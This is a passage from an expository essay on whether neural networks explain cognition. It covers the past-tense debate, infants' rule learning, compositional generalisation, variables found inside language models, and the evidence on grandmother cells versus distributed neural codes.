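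Many modellers reply to these criticisms that a theory cannot explain what it cannot predict. A theory of reading that cannot predict which words people misread has not explained their errors, however clear it is. Psychologists have also produced many intelligible theories that predict very little, so insisting on prediction is a useful discipline. Guest and Martin's logic supports this, since a model's failure to match the data counts against it.

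The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment suggesting that accurate prediction may not tend to lead to explanation. Keyon Vafa's group used Newton's laws to generate tens of millions of artificial orbits and trained a transformer on them. It then predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to infer the force of gravity, the results were nonsense, and the law implied by its answers changed with the subset of data. The network had learned many local shortcuts instead of the one principle that produced all the orbits. The essay compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets well for a thousand years by adding circles to circles. Newton's law hardly improved those predictions, but it also covered falling apples and the tides.

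This is strong evidence that a network can predict well without finding the simplest rule behind its data, but it doesn't show that the brain follows a simple rule. If the brain relies on many local shortcuts, a patchwork of them might be the correct explanation, even if it is hard to understand.

Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick, who lead research on AI and the brain at Brown University, are cautious. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), Serre said that accurate predictions do not mean that a model's mechanisms match "the true ones that are happening in your brain". The Transmitter's *Trading places* suggests intervening to find out whether they match. A barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle by hand will not cause one. Causal relations are the predictive relations that still hold when we intervene, and scores based only on observation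 can't identify them.

### Explaining by task and constraint

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that trained networks can explain even if nobody can read their weights. In a pair of papers, *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*, they say we understand a system when we know what its behaviour depends on. In biology, much of this dependence runs top down. An eye has a lens because animals need sharp images, and evolution worked under physical limits. Training a network imitates this process. The modeller sets a task and some constraints, and training finds a mechanism that satisfies them.

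Cao and Yamins expect the brain's mechanism to be similar to the network's because the task is hard. Few systems can solve a hard task under tight constraints, so two that do are more likely to work in similar ways than two that solve an easy one. If so, a network that learns to recognise objects in real photographs explains why visual neurons respond as they do, because most other arrangements wouldn't have worked. Cao and Yamins also suggest that, since people's brains differ in detail, a model should correspond to a brain about as closely as two brains correspond to each other.

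This answers McCloskey better than accuracy alone does, because it identifies the task and the constraints as the features that are supposed to produce the resemblance. Modellers can also test this claim by changing the task and seeing whether the resemblance disappears.

By this standard, Centaur explains very little about memory. People forget long lists because something limits what they can hold in mind, and nothing in Centaur's design corresponds to that limit. Centaur fits people's choices on ordinary tasks because its training rewarded matching them, so the limit does not emerge from anything else in the model either. The argument from difficulty is also weaker when a network has far more data or memory than a brain, because extra resources allow more ways to solve the same task.

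### When a network carries out an algorithm

Cao and Yamins explain why a network might come to resemble a brain. How the network works is a separate question, and Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard propose a criterion for answering it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). On their account, a network carries out an algorithm if we can match parts of the network to steps of the algorithm so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step.

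Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly. It might add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Its answers are the same either way, so we can't tell which from its behaviour. To find out, we can run it on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 4, 5 and 7. We then replace the pattern that we think holds the intermediate sum in the first run with the corresponding pattern from the second.

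| Algorithm | Intermediate sum for 1, 2, 3 | Intermediate sum for 4, 5, 7 | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the first two numbers first | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Add the last two numbers first | 5 | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

An answer of 12 supports the first algorithm and an answer of 13 the second. If the network gives 12 for this swap and the corresponding answers for many others, we have good evidence that it uses the first algorithm, even if we can't interpret its thousands of units one by one. Jonas and Kording's removals were also interventions, but they did not test a hypothesis about what any part of the chip represented.

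The criterion also bears on whether a network "merely implements" a symbolic program. This has been hard to settle by argument, but with this method we can look for patterns that act as the program's variables. Suppose a network is processing "John loves Mary" and we replace its pattern for John as the agent with its pattern for Bill. If everything the network does next matches what it would do for "Bill loves Mary", the agent is a variable for that network.

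The method has two problems. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if we allow arbitrarily complicated ways of matching activity patterns to an algorithm's steps, almost any network counts as carrying out almost any algorithm. So researchers have to restrict the matching, usually to simple linear patterns, and justify the restriction. The second problem is that a result about a network doesn't show how the brain works. Nobody can yet swap patterns of activity in a person in this way, so the method mostly produces hypotheses for neuroscientists to test by cruder means.

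### Networks as model organisms

If researchers can intervene on networks so freely, they could take McCloskey's comparison with animals literally, as Toneva (2026) proposes in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. A classical model contains the mechanisms its builders believe in, whereas a pretrained language model is more like a mouse or a fruit fly, a complicated system that neuroscientists did not design and have to investigate before they can learn from it.

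Toneva gives the example of a model trained only on written text that nevertheless predicted activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words usually have more sounds, so a network that tracks letters will seem to track sounds. When Toneva's group removed the information about word length, the model could no longer predict this activity. The group could catch the mistake because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well, and Toneva warns that similar coincidences could mislead researchers in areas they know less about.

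Toneva's group also trains language models further on brain recordings of people listening to stories, a method they call brain-tuning. The tuned models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and they use features beyond word length. Researchers would still have to work out what those features are. The method is new and needs a lot of brain data.

In *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (The Transmitter, 2026), Marc Coutanche, a psychologist at Rice University, objected to calling neural networks model organisms. Mice and people share ancestors, which gives us a reason to expect that a mechanism in one will also occur in the other. Networks have no such ancestry, and Coutanche also fears that the name could distort funding. Without shared ancestry, someone who finds a mechanism in a network needs another reason to expect it in the brain. Cao and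 Yamins appeal to the task that networks and brains share, but that is a weaker reason than shared descent.

### Brain models and bodies

Similar questions now apply to networks that learn directly from brain recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building them in 2026. In *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body.

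The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the worry that these models have too many parameters for anyone to extract a simple idea from them, as physicists can with Newton's laws, and that they may remain "incredible prediction machines". However, researchers can run far more experiments on an accurate model than on any animal, then repeat the most informative ones on the animal, as they did with images designed to excite particular neurons.

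*Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, makes the case for modelling the body as well as the brain. A brain receives information only through sense organs and acts only through muscles, so the body determines much of the problem that the brain has to solve. The essay describes a video of a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock, moved only by the water and the shape of its body. A network trained to predict swimming might therefore learn to control movements that a living fish's brain can leave to its body. The essay predicts that the fruit fly will be the first animal with a full model of both, because researchers now have wiring diagrams of its brain and nerve cord, as well as realistic simulations of its body. They could then make a simulated fly walk over uneven ground and study how its circuits and legs correct a stumble together.

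The argument is most convincing for movement. It is less clear how much a body would add to a model of reading or of choosing between products. For example, Centaur makes mistakes with lists of digits because its memory has no limit, and a body wouldn't add one.

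## Whether networks acquire rules: verbs, artificial grammars and new combinations

Researchers can test whether a learner has a rule by giving it something new. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented animal called a wug, then a drawing of two of them, and many children said "wugs", a word they could not have memorised. Variants of this wug test recur throughout the dispute over whether networks acquire rules, starting with the past tense of English verbs.

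### A network that learns verbs

Children learning English often begin by using a few past tenses, mostly irregular, correctly. Later they start to say "comed" or "camed" and to add *-ed* to invented verbs. Eventually the correct irregular forms come back. The traditional explanation was that in the middle stage the child had discovered a rule and applied it too widely. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network could go through the same stages without containing the rule. They compared the idea to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from the forces between balls of wax and not from a plan.

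Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden units. Each unit stood for a sequence of three sound features, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain kind. The input was the sound of a verb, the target was the sound of its past tense, and a version of the delta rule adjusted the weights. They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each verb ten times. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran 190 further rounds on all 420.

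In the first ten rounds the network did well on the irregular verbs. From about round 11 to round 30 its output matched forms such as "gived" and "gaved" better than the correct "gave", and after that the correct forms gradually became the better match. As with rare exceptions in the reading model, the many regular words push shared weights one way, here towards *-ed*. Once the regular verbs produce few errors, they change the weights little, and the network learns mainly from the remaining errors on the irregular verbs.

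The network also matched children in some finer details. Errors that add *-ed* to the present form, such as "goed", came first, and errors that add it to the past form, such as "broked", became relatively more common later. Given 86 verbs it had never seen, the network produced some correct irregular forms, such as "wept" and "clung". The regular ending is a *t* sound in "walked" and a *d* sound in "jogged", and the network never strongly favoured the wrong one.

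### What Pinker and Prince found

In their long 1988 reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the network had got 24 of the 72 new regular verbs wrong. It had no clear answer for six of them, including "jump", and it offered "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". Pinker and Prince blamed the lack of a variable, a symbol that can stand for any verb stem, whatever it sounds like. The rule "add *-ed* to the stem" works for strange verbs as well as familiar ones. The network had only links between particular sounds, so it could fail when a new verb had the wrong sounds.

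Pinker and Prince also traced the dip in performance to the training schedule. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first batch and about 80% of the full set. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended this by pointing to the sudden growth of young children's vocabularies. But when Pinker and Prince checked transcripts of children's speech, about half of the verbs were regular at every stage, including when the children began to overregularise. Children therefore don't seem to experience the change in input that made the network worse.

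Another objection concerns verbs that sound alike but have different past tenses. We say that someone *rang* a bell, *wrung* out a cloth and *ringed* a city with walls. A network whose only input is the sound of the verb has to give all three the same past tense.

Perhaps Pinker and Prince's most important point was that a learner using rules could share some of the network's successes. They sketched one that forms candidate rules, strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it, and lets the rules compete. It too would learn gradually and overregularise for a while, so gradual learning and competition are weak evidence for networks over rules.

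Pinker and Prince later stressed that they had never claimed that networks could not learn the past tense in principle. In an online exchange, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that researchers could either study a particular kind of network, which makes testable predictions, or generalise to networks that can compute anything. The second kind, they argued, explain nothing without the rules they happen to implement, and "you can't have it both ways". Their warning is relevant to later work because the networks became much more powerful.

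### Better networks on the same verbs

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, repeated the task with a design from machine translation, in which one recurrent network reads the verb sound by sound and another writes the past tense the same way. This design replaced the sound triples, under which "silt" and "slit" had nothing in common. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, gave every verb equal weight, and held some out for testing. They also ran a rule-learning program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes.

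| Verbs | Network | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| New regular verbs | 98.9% correct | 100% |
| Irregular verbs seen in training | 97.6% | 0% |
| New irregular verbs | 28.6% | 0% |

All the network's errors on new irregular verbs were overregularisations like "throwed", as we would expect from a person who had never met the verb. It produced no blends like "ated". It also went back and forth between regular and irregular forms without any change in the mixture of verbs. For "cling" it gave "clinged" after 5 passes, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14 and "clung" after 18. Some researchers have described a similar oscillation in children, though Kirov and Cotterell did not claim that their network learns as children do.

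This addresses the objection that networks cannot learn the past tense well, but not the objection about verbs that sound alike, because the network's input is still only sound.

Kirov and Cotterell also compared the network with adults who had made up past tenses for invented verbs, and reported that it matched them better than the rule learner did. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, found that how well the network matched people depended on chance. They trained 20 copies that differed only in their random starting weights and in which of two verb lists they used. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlation with people's answers for the regular forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Kirov and Cotterell's published figure was near the top of that range.

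Each copy of the network may be like one person, in which case only the average of many copies should match people's answers. To test this, Corkery and colleagues trained 50 copies and pooled 100 answers from each for every verb. Like people, the pooled copies produced more irregular forms for invented verbs that sound like many real irregular ones. But they matched the differences between individual verbs poorly, and they fit people's answers worse than the older rule-based model did.

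That rule-based model makes it harder to describe the debate as networks against rules. Prasada and Pinker's *Generalisation of regular and irregular morphological patterns* (1993) reported that people add *-ed* to odd-sounding verbs like "ploamph" as readily as to ordinary ones like "plip", whereas the 1986 network did not. People therefore look as if they are using a rule that ignores sound. But McClelland and Patterson list evidence that people acquire the regular past tense gradually and that both sound and meaning affect how they use it, as network models predict. Albright and Hayes also found that sound matters, but they explained it with many specific rules, each with its own degree of confidence. So if regular verbs are sensitive to sound, that counts against a single rule that applies equally to every stem, but not against rules in general.

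Other languages are harder for the networks. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) reports limitations of the same kind of network on German plurals, where no one ending covers most nouns. In Spanish, the irregular stem of *pongo* ("I put") reappears in *ponga* and *pongas* but not in *pones*. According to *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), transformers extend patterns like this to new verbs more than people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares such networks with 107 Spanish speakers who had completed the forms of 15 invented verbs, and finds that none of the networks generalized the pattern as people do.

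Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who "won" the debate, though they argued that its emphasis on the statistics of language had spread widely. The connectionists were right on the narrower point that a network can learn the past tense, but it is much more doubtful that any of these networks learns it as people do.

### Syllables that infants had never heard

In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants could extend a pattern to new syllables. For two minutes, each infant heard three-syllable sentences that followed one pattern, either ABA, as in "ga ti ga", or ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long each infant looked towards the sound. Fifteen of the 16 infants in the first experiment looked longer when the new sentence broke the pattern they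 had heard. The infants could not have recognised the pattern from particular syllables, so Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants represent something like "the third item is the same as the first", with variables in place of syllables.

A simple network fails this test. Suppose it has one input unit and one output unit per syllable, and learns to predict the third syllable from the first two. The input unit for "wo" was off throughout training, so the delta rule never changed its weights and it predicts nothing. Adding hidden units doesn't help, because the output unit for "wo" was only trained to stay off.

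One obvious fix is to code each syllable as a pattern of sound features, so that new syllables share units with old ones. But in a second experiment, Marcus and colleagues chose syllables so that infants could not rely on the order of voiced and voiceless consonants, and the infants still succeeded.

Connectionists offered several networks that passed. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained theirs to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before. Marcus objected that this training signal already contained the rule, since something outside the network had to compare the syllables. Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale reported success in 2001 with a network that did not use such a signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley objected in 2005 that this network had not really acquired the grammar, and Shultz and Bale replied the next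 year.

The evidence from infants is also less clear than it seems, because they had already heard speech for seven months and may have learned to notice repetition before the experiment. If so, it is fair to train a network in advance, but the question becomes how infants learned to compare sounds.

### New combinations of known words

Marcus tested networks on new items in a familiar pattern. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested them on familiar items in new arrangements, the case at issue in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity. They trained recurrent networks, like those used for the past tense, to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. When they split the commands at random between training and testing, the networks got more than 99% of the new ones right. When they instead showed a network "jump" only by itself, together with many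 combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice", it got only about 1% of the new commands with "jump" right.

A person who learns a new verb can immediately use it with "twice". The network had every part it needed and had seen the pattern many times, but its training did not reward it for treating "jump" like the other verbs. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that newer architectures alone do not solve the problem.

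In 2023 Lake and Baroni changed the training instead, using meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each of the 100,000 practice problems had its own small grammar, a few worked examples and some new phrases to translate. The words' meanings changed from problem to problem, so the network had to work them out from the examples rather than memorise them.

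Lake and Baroni gave the same sort of problem to 25 people. After 14 examples showing, for instance, that "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant doing something three times, they had to translate new phrases. People gave the answer the grammar required about 81% of the time, and the network about 82%. The network also made errors like people's, such as writing one circle for each word regardless of its meaning. It also nearly solved the "jump" problem, but it failed when the correct answer was longer than any in training.

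Critics reply that the training supplied the skill. The researchers knew which ability they wanted, wrote 100,000 exercises to teach it, and put people's typical mistakes into some of the practice answers. The similarity between the network's errors and people's is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the network had made those errors without being trained on them.

The experiment shows that a standard network can acquire systematic behaviour even when its designers build in no symbolic machinery, which many people had doubted. Whether children acquire it in a similar way depends on whether ordinary life contains anything like those exercises. Children constantly practise combining words, but unlike the network, they are not given a new language for each exercise.

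### Symbols as the problem, networks as the mechanism

Networks now write long mathematical proofs in formal languages, and a computer program checks every step and rejects any proof that contains an illegal one. The claim that networks cannot follow formal rules is therefore no longer tenable. These proofs don't show that people reason in the same way, and neither does networks' success at chess and Go.

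Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, argue that the usual evidence for symbols in the mind is now much weaker. People combine ideas freely, produce sentences nobody has said before, and learn from few examples. Networks now do all three to a large extent. For example, about 67% of the sentences generated by the early language model GPT-2 had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. If a system without built-in symbols can do these things, the fact that people do them does not show that people think in symbols.

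They don't want to discard symbols, though. They propose that symbolic systems belong to Marr's computational level, where they describe the problem a mind has to solve, and that networks describe the mechanism that approximately solves it. A grammar would then be to a speaker roughly what the laws of aerodynamics are to a bird, which flies without consulting them even though we need them to understand why its wings work.

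One advantage of this proposal is that it explains imperfect behaviour. Both people and language models judge a logical argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with world knowledge. A mechanism that only approximates logic should make such mistakes, whereas a purely symbolic theory needs something extra to explain them.

The weak point is the claim that symbolic systems generated the data language models learn from. This is clearly true of computer code and formal proofs. But people wrote the ordinary text, and the two sides disagree about whether people are symbolic systems. If human speakers are networks that only approximate a grammar, then language models learned from other networks when they trained on ordinary text.

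### Variables inside trained networks

The proposal also leaves open whether a network solves these problems without anything resembling a variable or acquires variables through training. If it acquires variables, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the network implements a symbol system after all.

In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues examined the internal workings of large language models as the models solved problems with the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had used. They described a three-step process carried out by attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another.

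1. Early heads mark each item by its relation to the others, in effect as "A" or "B", regardless of which word it is.
2. Middle heads continue the pattern of marks, for instance by predicting that an A comes next.
3. Late heads look up which word is currently marked A, and the model produces it.

When the researchers transferred the activity of these heads between problems, the model's answers changed as this account predicts. The mechanism it describes is close to what Marcus said infants must have and simple networks lack. Griffiths and colleagues, including Webb, accept that such findings can be read as showing a form of symbol processing.

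Other circuits are less impressive. When a language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one, "Mary". The circuit gives the right answer by finding the name that isn't repeated, not by identifying who receives the drink. It breaks when the sentence's syntax changes slightly, as Griffiths and colleagues note, but a variable for the recipient should still work after such changes.

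Finding information in a network also does not show that the network uses it. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that the sound feature that decides between "a" and "an" lies along a single direction in the numerical codes that language models use for words. The next step is a wug test on the model itself, with invented words whose codes differ only along that direction. If the model's choice of article changes with that difference, the model is applying the feature to new words and not just remembering which article goes with each familiar word.

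These findings suggest that training can produce something like variables in some tasks and shortcuts in others, often in the same network. This fits the view that symbol processing comes in degrees better than it fits either camp's original position. But the evidence concerns transformers, whose attention mechanism lets one position look up the contents of another. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to the way a computer addresses its memory, so the design may already supply part of what symbol processing requires.

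### What the training has to contain

Large language models learn from trillions of words or parts of words. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a person needs between 10 million and 100 million words, so even at the high end the models need roughly ten thousand times as much. Models trained on amounts closer to a person's have much less impressive linguistic abilities. Large language models also train on large amounts of code, and some are trained to reason using programs that check their answers. Children encounter formal systems too, mostly at school, but they speak in sentences years earlier.

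*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a wug test in which people and language models inflected 30 invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is, presumably because larger communities produce more text. If the models learned rules as easily as children do, the extra text should have made little difference.

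Researchers have also trained networks on the amount of language a child hears, and on video from cameras that record the wearer's view. These networks do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. This may be partly due to their architecture or training method, so it does not prove that no network could learn from a child's experience. But the children who said "wugs" had heard no more than 100 million words by these estimates, and had no training on computer code.

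## Whether the brain's own codes are distributed

Connectionists claim that the brain, like most of their models, uses distributed representations, in which each neuron helps code many things. If each concept instead had its own neuron or small group of neurons, connectionists would be wrong about one of their central claims, even if their models matched people's behaviour.

Neuroscientists call a neuron that stands for one concept a grandmother cell. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, the name comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. In the joke, a surgeon cures a man tormented by thoughts of his mother by removing the brain cells that represent her, then moves on to grandmother cells. In Discover's (2009) retelling, the patient still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursday nights, but not who cooked them.

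### What each kind of code can hold

With a local code, 20 on-off units can represent 20 items. If every combination of active units can stand for a different item, the same 20 units can represent 2^20 items, or about a million. Sparse codes, in which only a small fraction of the units are active for any one item, fall in between. If exactly three of the 20 units are active for each item, they can represent 1,140 items.

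Overlap between patterns produces both generalisation and interference. Sparse patterns overlap less, so they produce less of both. In 1971 David Marr suggested that sparse patterns are useful in the hippocampus, which has to store new memories quickly without damaging old ones. McClelland and colleagues argued in 1995 that the cortex needs more widely distributed codes because it has to generalise.

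Distributed codes have a further problem when several items are active at once. Here are four people in both kinds of code.

| Active item | Distributed code | Local code |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Bill | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Carol | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Dan | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |
| Ann and Bill together | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Carol and Dan together | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the distributed code, we can't tell from the last two patterns which pair is present. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe. It differs from the problem of binding names to roles, which is working out who loves whom when we already know that John and Mary are involved.

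The superposition catastrophe threatens dense codes much more than sparse ones. Suppose 1,000 on-off units represent a million items with random patterns, and someone has to keep seven of the items in mind. A unit is on if any of the seven items uses it, and an item seems to be present if all its units are on. If each item uses 500 units, about 99% of the units are on, and about 20,000 absent items seem to be present. If each item uses only 10 units, at most 70 are on, and the chance that even one absent item seems to be present is less than one in 600,000. The code is still distributed, since each unit takes part in about 10,000 patterns. Real patterns aren't random, though, and similar items would be easier to confuse.

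Jeffrey Bowers, the psychologist who criticised Centaur, thinks the superposition catastrophe may explain why some cortical neurons are so selective. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), which he co-wrote, reports that a recurrent network trained to hold several words at once developed units that each responded to a single letter or word, and developed more of them when it had to hold more words.

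A follow-up by Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested whether such codes prevent generalisation. The network had to repeat lists of words drawn from 1,000 possible consonant-vowel-consonant words. After training on 30 words, it could repeat lists of those words but failed badly on new ones. After training on 300, it also did very well on new words, and it learned local codes only in this second case. This is some evidence against the view that networks generalise because their patterns overlap.

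However, a network cannot have a unit for a word it has never encountered, so the units that helped with new words presumably stood for sounds. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland point out that a code is local or distributed only relative to a set of items. The letter units of the interactive activation model, for example, are local for letters but distributed for words. Similarly, a network with one unit per sound has a distributed code for words.

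### Neurons that respond to one person

The best-known evidence for something like grandmother cells comes from eight people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes, mostly in the medial temporal lobe, the region in and around the hippocampus, to find where the patients' seizures began. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from 993 units while the patients looked at pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. About a third of the units were single neurons, and the rest were small clusters whose signals the researchers could not separate.

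Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and each responded to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. One neuron fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with an average of nearly five spikes in 300 milliseconds, and was almost silent for most of the other 80 pictures. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. Eight units responded both to pictures of a person or object and to the matching written name.

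One cluster responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought that both buildings were the Sydney Opera House, so the response apparently followed what the patient believed the picture showed. Later work supports this interpretation. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, found that such neurons, unlike neurons in visual cortex, usually don't carry information about which picture of a person is on the screen. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, found that the responses don't depend on context either. Researchers now call these neurons concept cells.

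Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each neuron codes for one thing. Some units responded to two people, and half an hour of testing covers only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. The researchers also found it suspicious that they had so quickly found something a neuron responded to, which suggests that each neuron responds to several things. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

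### How many other things such a neuron responds to

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues quantified this suspicion in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions. In a typical session they recorded 42 units and showed 88 pictures. If each unit responded to just one of 10,000 familiar things, we would expect 42 × 88 / 10,000 = 0.37 responsive units per session, but they found about eight.

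They concluded that each neuron probably responds to between 0.2% and 1% of the things a person knows, with a central estimate of 0.54%. If an adult can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, about five million would respond to each kind of object.

Waydo and colleagues regarded 0.54% as an upper bound, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and because the patients already knew many of the people in the pictures. They also assumed that every neuron is equally selective, which looks doubtful because it implies about 16 responsive units per session, twice as many as they found. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, reanalysed the 2005 data without that assumption and found two populations. Fewer than about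 5% of the cells have a distributed code, and the rest are so much more selective that some could be grandmother cells. Most of what we know about concept cells may therefore come from the less selective minority.

Alternatively, the cells might signal that something is familiar or recent, rather than what it is. A neuron could then respond to only a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking, although millions of neurons would still respond to each one.

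### Responding to a thing and coding for it

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), Bowers argued that neuroscientists had rejected local codes too quickly. His central distinction was between what a neuron responds to and what it codes for. In the interactive activation model, the input BLUR partly activates the unit for BLUE, but that unit still stands for BLUE. Likewise, a neuron could respond weakly to many people but code for only one, and the brain would recognise that person when the neuron's firing passed a threshold.

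Plaut and McClelland replied that to show a neuron responds to only one thing, researchers would have to test it on all possible things. In one study of monkeys, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to only one of 27 faces, but it might also have responded to faces outside the study, or to a feature that none of the other 26 had. Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate counts distinct things, so if a neuron responded to only one thing, and that was 0.2% of all the things a person knows, the person would know only 500 things.

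They also question how finely local units should divide the world. McClelland can recognise a tulip in a vase without having seen that particular tulip before, so there cannot be one unit per object. A single unit for all tulips solves this but cannot distinguish between two tulips. However finely we divide tulips into kinds, local units will miss some distinction that matters in some situation. Distributed coding can represent the two tulips with patterns that overlap a great deal but not completely.

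Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, quotes the answer from 2010 that the theory covers only familiar categories. McClelland needs a unit for a specific tulip only if he can identify it, and the neurons active across his whole visual system may explain why each tulip looks distinct. This is a reasonable answer about recognition, but it requires conceding that a distributed pattern carries the information that distinguishes one tulip from another.

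Bowers has a stronger case against some of the evidence used to reject grandmother cells. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao showed that about 200 neurons in monkeys' visual cortex jointly coded human faces, with each neuron tracking one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space". They concluded that this ruled out cells for individual faces. But the monkeys did not know the faces, and no theory predicts a grandmother cell for a stranger. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) say that most of the evidence against grandmother cells has the same flaw. They want researchers to compare neurons with the units of local models, using stimuli the animal can identify.

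Both positions can accommodate a wide range of findings. Bowers can treat any extra response as a weak response to something similar. Plaut and McClelland say that connectionism doesn't specify how many units should be active for an item, or whether the things a unit responds to should resemble each other. They think both depend on training, and that unsystematic tasks such as recognising faces and words lead to sparser codes. If so, finding sparse codes is neither a problem for connectionism nor much evidence for it. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, proposed treating local and distributed codes as parts of one continuum and measuring how sparse the codes are in each brain area. They expected sparseness to vary, with early sensory areas probably using distributed codes and higher areas sparser ones.

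The location of concept cells, in the medial temporal lobes, also limits what we can conclude from them. People who lose both medial temporal lobes can generally still perceive pictures, so concept cells are probably more important for memory than for recognising what is in front of us. Connectionists also expected to find sparse codes in this region. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga published in May 2026, contrasts concept cells with the more distributed representations that support general knowledge in the neocortex.

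### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and following rules, look like the opposite of grandmother cells. They respond to combinations of things, such as a particular picture in a particular task, and the combinations seem to follow no pattern. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues called this *mixed selectivity* in 2013 and argued that it is useful.

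Suppose a monkey sees a shape that is red or green and square or round, and has to press a lever if the shape is red or square but not both. This is the exclusive-or problem from the first section. If one neuron fires for red and another for square, a readout neuron that adds up weighted signals from these two cannot solve the task. It can if it also receives signals from a third neuron that fires only for red squares. There are 16 ways to assign "press" or "don't press" to the four combinations of color and shape. A readout neuron can learn 14 of them from the first two neurons, and all 16 with the third. The third neuron has to combine color and shape nonlinearly, because a neuron that fired in proportion to redness plus squareness would add no new information for the readout neuron.

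Neuroscientists describe this in terms of *population geometry*. Each neuron's firing rate is one axis of a space, and each situation is a point in it. The arrangement of the points determines what other neurons can easily read out. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the arrangement, and that nonlinear mixing raises it.

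Rigotti and colleagues analysed neural recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two pictures, in 24 combinations of sequence and task. Even after they removed each neuron's individual preference for one aspect of the task, they could still decode that aspect from the population. The dimensionality of the population's activity also collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors, which suggests that the animals relied on this dimensionality. This is good evidence for distributed coding, stronger than finding that many neurons are active.

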